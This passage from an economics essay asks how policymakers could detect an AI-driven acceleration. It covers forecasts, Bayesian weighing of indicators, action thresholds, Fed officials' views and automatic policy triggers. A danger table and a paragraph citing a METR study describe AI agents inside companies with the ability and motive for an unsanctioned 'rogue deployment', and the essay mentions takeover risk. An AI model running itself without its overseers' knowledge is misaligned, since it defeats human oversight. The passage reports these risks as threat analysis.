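Other forecasters have reacted more cautiously. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns against treating it as the expected case. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an explosion in AI ability would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil and Kokotajlo both thought the danger was large enough to need a plan.

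Christiano is now much less confident that years of visible growth would come before superintelligence. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three on the current path, and the risk of an AI takeover in that year at around 10%. World output is not close to doubling in four years, so if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output doubled within a year soon afterward, that would be a fast takeoff by his own definition.

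### What a year's delay costs

If growth exploded, policymakers would probably need about a year to be sure that it wasn't a strong recovery. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons, the length of task a model completes half the time, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The increase during any delay is:

increase = 2 to the power of (months of delay ÷ 3.6)

A 12-month delay contains 3.33 doublings, which multiply the time horizon by about 10. The table starts from the current 27 hours.

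| Delay | Increase | Time horizon at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 33 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks |
| 24 months | 100 times | 2,700 hours, or more than a working year |
| 36 months | 1,000 times | 27,000 hours, or about 14 working years |

The 12-month row gives an optimistic estimate for economic signals because it counts the delay only from when growth rises. If firms need two years to put a new ability to use and policymakers need another year to detect the effect, the total delay is 36 months. Standard statistical methods took at least that long to detect the acceleration of the 1990s.

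On the other hand, a tenfold longer horizon doesn't make a model ten times as dangerous, and horizons on real work seem to be shorter and to grow more slowly. If they double every nine months, they grow 2.5-fold during a year's delay. Horizon growth could also speed up or slow down. Still, a safety measure designed for the models that existed when economic growth began to rise could be badly out of date by the time anyone was sure of the change.

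Direct investigation has delays too. METR published its review of the July 15 models on November 5, 113 days later, so time horizons had roughly doubled by then. That delay is much shorter than a year, but METR could do the review only because Anthropic gave it access.

### Korinek's four groups of harbingers

The economist Anton Korinek proposed a broader watch list two years before these forecasts. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, suggests monitoring four groups of signs that AI is approaching human ability across all cognitive work:

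- research breakthroughs, particularly those that automate AI research itself
- the performance of new products on established benchmarks
- the use of AI across the economy
- financial markets, including investment, share prices and interest rates

Research breakthroughs should appear first, and Korinek singles out speed-ups like the one at Anthropic. He had early evidence in 2024, including an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant finished coding tasks 56% faster. However, the combined effect of many small advances is hard to judge, and companies can keep the important ones secret.

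Product releases are easy to follow, but they come after the abilities they reveal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Mind the Gaps* describes a widening gap between the best models, which companies keep to themselves, and those the public can use. A dangerous model might never become a product, in which case surveys of AI use would not cover it.

Markets can react much sooner than output. Kokotajlo accepts that the market value of leading AI projects would be a much better guide to danger than GDP. Yet AI shares fell heavily in October and November 2026, partly because of worries about financing, just as evidence of faster research appeared. Interest rates are even harder to interpret, since fear of extinction and hope of a boom can both raise them.

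AI companies' revenue is another fast economic signal. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Much of that acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total, because its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI's had been growing three- to fourfold.

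Suppose one company starts with $10 billion in revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Revenue growth can also slow while research speeds up. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed during the third quarter of 2026, while METR was finding that the company's research had accelerated.

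### Which dangers would show in economic data?

Economic signals suit dangers that work through the economy. The table gives my rough judgment of six dangers.

| Danger | Where it might show | Would the signal come in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread job loss | Hiring in exposed jobs, hours worked, pay | Probably, if firms replace people over several years |
| Concentration of wealth | Profits, share prices, the labor share | Probably, though other causes can look the same |
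| Firms handing important decisions to AI | Use of AI without human review | Perhaps, if surveys asked about it |
| A takeover by one very capable system | Value of the company that built it, at best | Probably not |
| AI agents acting without permission inside a company | The company's own monitoring | No economic signal likely |
| A catastrophic weapon made with AI's help | Security research and intelligence | No economic signal likely |

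Job loss comes with the most warning because employers usually stop hiring before they dismiss people. If the shortfall of young workers in occupations exposed to AI spread to older workers, governments could expand support for displaced workers before most of the losses occurred. A company that replaced its staff all at once would leave less time.

Concentration of wealth should also appear early. Share prices rise when investors expect profits, so the owners of AI companies become richer on paper years before those profits arrive. The labor share would then show whether income was moving from workers to owners, though not whether AI was the cause. Owners can also use their wealth to gain political influence well before growth rates change.

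Loss of control inside an AI company is a realistic possibility, and it could leave no trace in the economy until it was too late. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June 2026, describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running on their own without people knowing. Official US productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 was an unremarkable 1.4%.

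## How should policymakers act on an uncertain signal?

Policymakers will probably have to make decisions about AI before the evidence is conclusive, and waiting for certainty is also a decision that can turn out badly. One way to choose is to estimate the probability of an acceleration and act if it exceeds a threshold. The threshold would depend on how much harm would come from acting on a false alarm and how much from failing to respond to a real acceleration.

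### From a signal to a probability

The estimate starts with a prior, which is the probability before anyone looks at an indicator. The US productivity trend has clearly risen once since 1973, around 1995. Once in about 50 years is roughly 2% a year, or 10% over five years. Suppose an indicator gives a signal in 80% of five-year periods with an acceleration and in 20% of those without one. In 1,000 such periods:

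1. 100 have an acceleration, and the indicator gives a signal in 80 of them.
2. 900 have none, and the indicator gives a false alarm in 180 of them.
3. Of the 260 signals, 80 are correct, so a signal raises the probability from 10% to 31%.

Suppose accelerations occur in 100 of 1,000 periods, and an indicator gives a signal in 80% of the periods with an acceleration and 20% of those without. It gives 80 correct signals and 180 false alarms, so more than two-thirds of its signals are false alarms because accelerations are rare. If a second indicator is just as accurate and makes unrelated errors, both give a signal in 64 of the 100 periods with an acceleration and in 36 of the 900 without. When both give a signal, the probability of an acceleration is therefore 64 ÷ (64 + 36) = 64%.

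The answer depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior | After one signal | After two independent signals |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 14% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% |
| 30% | 63% | 87% |

Two officials can agree about every indicator and still disagree about the economy if they start with different estimates of how likely an acceleration is. Someone who thinks AI is unlike any earlier technology might start at 30%, while someone who remembers the false alarm of the early 1980s might start well below 10%. The indicators' accuracy rates are also guesses, because one clear acceleration in 50 years is not enough to measure how often an indicator detects one.

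### Two signals from one boom

Suppose the two indicators are chip designers' profits and imports of computers. Both rise when companies build data centers, whether or not AI later makes anyone more productive. Say that 135 of the 900 periods without an acceleration contain a data-center boom, and that each of these booms sets off both indicators. Each indicator also gives 45 false alarms for unrelated reasons, so each still gives 180 in total and is as accurate on its own as before.

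But the two indicators now give false alarms together in about 138 periods instead of 36. The probability after both signals is 64 ÷ (64 + 138) = 32%, so the second indicator adds one percentage point.

Policymakers in 2026 already know that a data-center boom is under way, so they can learn almost nothing more from indicators that any such boom would set off. The prices of services that AI can do, such as preparing tax returns, would be more useful because any false signals they give would have other causes.

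Officials can also create false agreement between signals by influencing the markets they monitor. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, described a "hall-of-mirrors problem" in a speech at Jackson Hole in August (Warsh, 2026, in *In Our Time*). If investors take their view of the economy from the Fed while the Fed takes its view from market prices, both can miss new developments. For example, a rise in AI shares after a chairman's speech about an AI boom is not independent evidence of the boom.

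### The threshold for acting

Let F be the cost of acting on a false alarm and M the cost of failing to act when the acceleration is real. If the probability of an acceleration is p, acting costs (1 − p) × F on average and not acting costs p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when p is above this threshold:

threshold = F ÷ (F + M)

The table applies the formula to four decisions, with a prior of 10%. The costs are only illustrative.

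| Decision | Cost of false alarm to cost of miss | Threshold | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add AI questions to a business survey | 1 to 19 | 5% | None |
| Prepare a support program for displaced workers | 1 to 4 | 20% | One signal |
| Postpone a small rise in interest rates | 1 to 1 | 50% | Two independent signals |
| Cut interest rates sharply | 3 to 1 | 75% | Three independent signals |

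For most decisions, policymakers need to know whether the probability is high enough to justify a specific action, not whether AI has already transformed the economy. The same 31% can justify hiring staff for a support program but be far too low to justify a rate cut. Even a very low probability may be enough when missing a danger could be catastrophic. If a miss would do 99 times as much harm as a needless precaution, the threshold for acting is 1%, and waiting for an economic signal makes no sense.

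Many decisions are also adjustable. A 31% chance of a one-point rise in trend productivity growth raises the expected trend from 1.5% to about 1.8%. A central bank can use 1.8% in its forecasts and revise it each quarter, without declaring that transformative growth has begun.

John Williams, president of the New York Fed, favors policies that work reasonably well whichever trend turns out to be right. He argues in *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking* (Williams, 2026) that they are especially worthwhile because trend shifts are rare and estimates of them are very uncertain.

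### Does AI raise demand before supply?

Even if the Fed were certain of an acceleration, it would not know which way to move interest rates, because an acceleration justifies lower rates only if supply rises before spending does. For example, if the chance of an acceleration is 64% and there is an even chance that supply would rise first, the chance of an acceleration that justifies lower rates is only 32%.

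Economic models' predictions for interest rates and inflation depend on what people know and when firms spend. Williams simulated a rise in productivity growth that people recognize only gradually. They treat each gain as a one-time improvement, so real interest rates rise late, and lower business costs hold inflation down for a sustained period. If everyone recognizes the change at once, real rates rise immediately and inflation falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point. People have been expecting an AI boom for years, so by this reasoning a boom may do little to reduce inflation.

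Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026), in *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation*, model a technology that firms can't use until they have trained workers and reorganized. They start with a technology that could eventually make firms 1% more productive:

1. Firms raise their intangible investment by about 7% and move workers out of ordinary production.
2. Measured total factor productivity falls by about 0.4%, while hours worked rise 1.4%.
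3. Workers earn and spend more before the technology has raised output much, so inflation rises.

They then assume that the central bank fights inflation aggressively. Inflation rises by about 0.2 points less and hours rise by only 0.6%, but firms build almost the same amount of intangible capital. If that is right, keeping rates too high during an AI boom would do little to delay its benefits.

That result comes largely from an assumption. In the model, firms can hardly use the new technology without intangible capital, so they build that capital at almost any interest rate. The supporting evidence from bank loans is suggestive but limited. Since early 2023, credit for investment has grown about 6% more for companies in industries that supply the AI buildout than for other borrowers at the same bank, even though their loan rates rose 0.4 percentage points more. But those are mostly companies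 that sell to the buildout, and a hospital deciding whether to reorganize around AI could be much more sensitive to borrowing costs.

The US evidence for 2026 fits the demand-first case better. Rugaber's *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (2026) reports that AI construction has sharply raised demand for chips, electronic components, electricity and copper, and that smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record. Rising share prices also encourage households to spend. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) concluded in August that lower inflation from AI was possible but not yet evident. It also found that weak housing investment was offsetting the upward pressure that data centers put on interest rates.

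AI's share of the inflation is still hard to isolate. Consumer prices rose 3.7% in the year to September, and the Iran war had pushed up gasoline prices. Imports also meet much of the demand for AI equipment, so some of the pressure falls on producers abroad.

### What Fed officials think

Before his appointment, Warsh wrote that AI would be "a significant disinflationary force". As chairman he remains optimistic about the long run but has become more cautious about the next few years. The Fed raised its policy rate by a quarter point in September, its first increase since 2023. In October he called AI spending a "shock" that was affecting demand before supply, and said the path to greater wealth would probably be very bumpy (ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026)). On November 16 he spoke about job losses and a possible fall in share prices but, as Rugaber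 noted, did not mention inflation.

Many of his colleagues think inflation should come first. After data showed inflation had accelerated in October, several signaled support for further rate increases. The policy rate was then between 3.75% and 4%. Markets and analysts expected another quarter-point increase in December, Schneider (2026) reported in *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*.

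Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said in a November 13 speech, *New technology, old questions* (Jefferson, 2026), that permanently faster productivity growth could raise interest rates by making firms want to invest more, even if inflation fell. Six days later he said that the buildout was currently pushing inflation up and that relief from higher productivity would come only "in the future", but he gave no date.

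Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, makes the most direct case against keeping interest rates low in anticipation of productivity gains from AI. In August he rejected accepting somewhat higher inflation now in return for productivity later. He argued that this works only while people expect inflation to return to 2%, and that tolerating high inflation puts that expectation at risk (Derby (2026), in *Fed's Musalem argues against easy policy just to bolster productivity*). In November, in *Remarks on the U.S. Economy and Monetary Policy* (Musalem, 2026), he said that the economy did not yet appear to be in a period of high productivity growth and would probably need several rate increases before the spring of 2027. He looks 18 months ahead because he thinks monetary policy takes that long to work, so productivity gains that arrive in 2029 are no reason to keep rates low today.

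Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, told a Stanford audience on November 12 that the country had a technology-driven growth boom, but that AI's effect on productivity did not yet look comparable to that of electrification or the internet. She based the comparison on ten-year averages of productivity growth (Daly 2026, *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR's Policy Forum*), which respond slowly to change. If growth had risen by one percentage point three years ago, the ten-year average would be only 0.3 points higher.

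The main argument for lower rates is the harm from missing a real acceleration. An opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *Kevin Warsh just challenged the Fed's artificial speed limit on US growth*, warns that a Fed that underestimates the economy's capacity could restrain the investment that is expanding it. That harm is real, but a false alarm would probably do more harm now than in 1996. Greenspan declined to raise a policy rate that was already more than two points above inflation, while today's rate is barely above inflation of 3.7%. If a false alarm does three times as much harm as a miss, the probability of an acceleration must exceed 75% before the Fed eases, and even two independent signals would not justify easier policy.

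### Officials who want lower rates

Politicians have strong reasons to see a productivity boom. In late 2025 President Trump said he would choose a Fed chairman committed to lower borrowing costs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who ran the search, wanted someone open to making an early call like Greenspan's. Gulf Times reported that four of the five candidates had recently signaled they were open to it. Agreement is poor evidence about the economy when it helps a candidate get the job. Bessent also predicted that AI would start to affect productivity in the first half of 2026. Official estimates put productivity growth at 0.3% in the first quarter and 1.4% in the second.

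Policymakers can use the same arithmetic to decide how much to discount a biased official's judgment. Suppose an official who wants lower rates would announce a productivity boom in 90% of true accelerations and 60% of other times. The announcement raises the probability of an acceleration from 10% to only 14%. If the official does not announce one, the probability falls to about 3%. Warsh's October warning about demand is more informative than another optimistic speech would have been, because it weakened the case for the lower rates he had once favored.

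Bias can work in the other direction too. An official who has spent years fighting inflation may dismiss good productivity data as noise, and the Fed's staff were slow to accept the acceleration of the 1990s. Officials can guard against bias by stating in advance what evidence would change their minds. For example, an official who expects AI to lower inflation could say how far the prices of AI-exposed services should fall relative to other prices by the end of 2027.

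### The Fed's task force and its scenarios

In June 2026 Warsh announced five task forces, according to the Washington Examiner's *Warsh announces five task forces to overhaul Fed* (2026). One studies productivity and jobs, another studies the Fed's data sources, and the others cover communications, the balance sheet and inflation frameworks. Warsh asked for recommendations by the end of the year, though he has warned that some may be late. In August he said the task forces' work would not affect current decisions.

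The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen co-leads the Productivity and Jobs Task Force. Its other members include Charles "Chad" Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at Anthropic, and Asha Sharma. In *My Warsh decoder ring*, the economist Ethan Harris calls them "true believers" and says they have no need to meet because everyone already knows their conclusion.

At the task force's conference on November 16, Andreessen said that AI's economic impact would disappoint both utopians and doomers. He thinks regulation and weak competition will keep health care, education and housing from changing quickly, so growth might hardly rise (Brown 2026, *How tech leaders could shape the Fed's thinking on AI*). But he invests in technology companies, and Jones's employer is preparing to sell shares to the public. The Fed would be wise to have economists without such interests check the group's findings.

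At the conference, the head of the payments company Affirm said AI had made its engineers five times as productive and cut the cost of new features by 80%, which is the same gain stated two ways. The head of the health system Providence said software for transcribing appointments saved some doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day. Such reports can help policymakers decide where to look, as manufacturers' stories did for Greenspan in 1992, but companies with disappointing results are less likely to speak at a conference. Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) reports that economists there described AI use as "wide but shallow".

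Warsh also said that Fed staff had begun to model three scenarios (Stan, 2026, *Kevin Warsh says Fed staff are modelling AI from boom to slowdown*). The last column adds signs that could distinguish them early.

| Scenario | Growth | Employment | Possible early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers and owners share the gains | Above its long-run average | Near full employment | Real pay rises with productivity |
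| AI displaces workers | Above its long-run average | Unemployment rises | Hiring weakens among older workers in exposed jobs |
| AI disappoints | Slowdown, then recovery without productivity gains | Unemployment rises | Investment falls and AI users report no savings |

Warsh called the three scenarios illustrations, not forecasts, and said that some other outcome would probably prove most accurate (Pringle (2026), in *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*). Adding two missing scenarios would make the set more useful. One would start with a long period of high inflation before productivity improves, a danger Warsh had described a month earlier. The other would have output doubling within a few years, the case in which existing models would be least reliable and a plan most valuable.

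Policymakers need a separate plan for the disappointment scenario because the right policy could reverse quickly. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan simulated a boom in which firms invest for a year because they expect better technology, but it never arrives. When firms find out, they cut investment, workers lose income, and inflation falls below target. A central bank that had rightly raised rates during the boom would then have to cut them.

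### Cheap steps to take early

Better data are worth paying for even when an acceleration is unlikely. Suppose the government would waste $10 billion by starting a program for displaced workers after a false alarm, and failing to start it in a real acceleration would cost $30 billion. Starting the program has the lower expected cost only if the probability of an acceleration is above 25%. With a prior probability of 10% and no indicator, the government would not start it, at an expected cost of $3 billion. The table shows how indicators would lower that cost.

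| Indicator | Expected cost of false alarms | Expected cost of misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 20% false alarms, 80% of accelerations caught | $1.8 billion | $0.6 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 10% false alarms, 80% of accelerations caught | $0.9 billion | $0.6 billion | $1.5 billion |

Halving the false alarm rate saves another $900 million in this example, which would pay for a lot of surveys.

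Policymakers most obviously lack information about how firms use AI. Kristina McElheran, who studies the subject at the University of Toronto, told Gulf Times that they are "flying blind". At Jackson Hole, Warsh cited outside reports that the two leading AI companies were selling tokens, the units of text and other data their models process, at a rate of more than $100 billion a year. Statistical agencies could instead collect monthly token quantities and prices directly from the companies, broken down by customers' industries. US law already lets the agencies promise to use confidential data only for statistics.

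Linking payroll tax records to firms' answers about AI use would also help. The best evidence on young workers comes from one private company, and a government household survey shows a much smaller effect. With linked records, agencies could test which estimate is right and follow the same workers into new jobs.

In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. New York State has asked employers a similar question on its mass-layoff notices since March 2025. Both measures rely on employers to identify the cause. A company that uses AI and doesn't replace the clerks who resign may not know how many it would otherwise have hired. Investors may also reward a company for blaming layoffs on AI, while customers or unions may punish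 it. Employment by occupation and spending on AI would be easier to verify, and economists could use those figures to estimate AI's effect on jobs.

Governments can also write contingency plans cheaply. A labor department can check now whether its computer systems could handle twice as many benefit claims, and a finance ministry can estimate what would happen to tax revenue if labor's share of income fell by ten percentage points. These preparations would also help in an ordinary recession, so a false alarm would waste little money.

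### Policies that start automatically

A policy trigger is a rule, set in advance, that starts a policy when an indicator crosses a threshold. It saves the months legislators might spend arguing about whether the change is real. The United States already uses triggers for unemployment insurance. A state's extended benefits can start when the share of insured workers claiming benefits reaches 5% and is at least 20% higher than in the same period of the previous two years. A version for AI could extend benefits when employment among experienced workers in exposed occupations falls well behind employment elsewhere.

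The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a trigger for sending money to households in a recession. It fires when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. In July 2024 it fired but no recession followed, partly because unemployment had risen as more people looked for work. The rule had an excellent record until the labor market changed in an unusual way, and AI could easily cause changes that make other rules fail.

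Central banks have also tried numerical thresholds. In December 2012 the Fed said it would keep its policy rate near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5%, which it expected to be the case until about mid-2015. Unemployment had fallen to 6.7% by February 2014, partly because people had left the labor force, and the Fed dropped the threshold the next month. Warsh now rejects any mechanical rule for setting rates because economists don't understand the economy well enough to rely on one.

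Data revisions would make any trigger based on productivity unreliable. Suppose a policy starts when quarterly growth exceeds 4%. The first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was 3.6%, so the policy would not have started on November 5, but the revision to 4.9% would have started it on December 8. If the threshold were 2.5%, the first estimate for the fourth quarter of 2025 (2.8%) would have started a policy that the later estimate (1.8%) did not justify. Using a full year of data would reduce such errors but add delay.

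Companies could also game a trigger. If a tax starts when AI revenue passes a certain level, an AI company can bundle its models with other software or book sales abroad. If aid goes to industries that lose jobs to AI, employers have a reason to blame AI for every layoff. A president who doesn't want to pay for a program could also pressure the agency that publishes the indicator that triggers it.

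Several design choices make both errors and manipulation less damaging:

- The rule can require two indicators that are wrong for different reasons, such as payroll tax records and the prices of exposed services.
- Support can grow gradually with the indicator, so that a small error or a little manipulation changes the amount only slightly.
- A low line can start a review or a new data collection, while a higher one starts spending.
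- The policy can end automatically unless legislators renew it.

Someone also has to decide whether a threshold has been met. Anthropic, for example, judges for itself whether it has met its threshold for a dangerous acceleration in AI research, and it holds most of the evidence. Such a trigger would work better if an independent body had the right to see the underlying data and the authority to decide.
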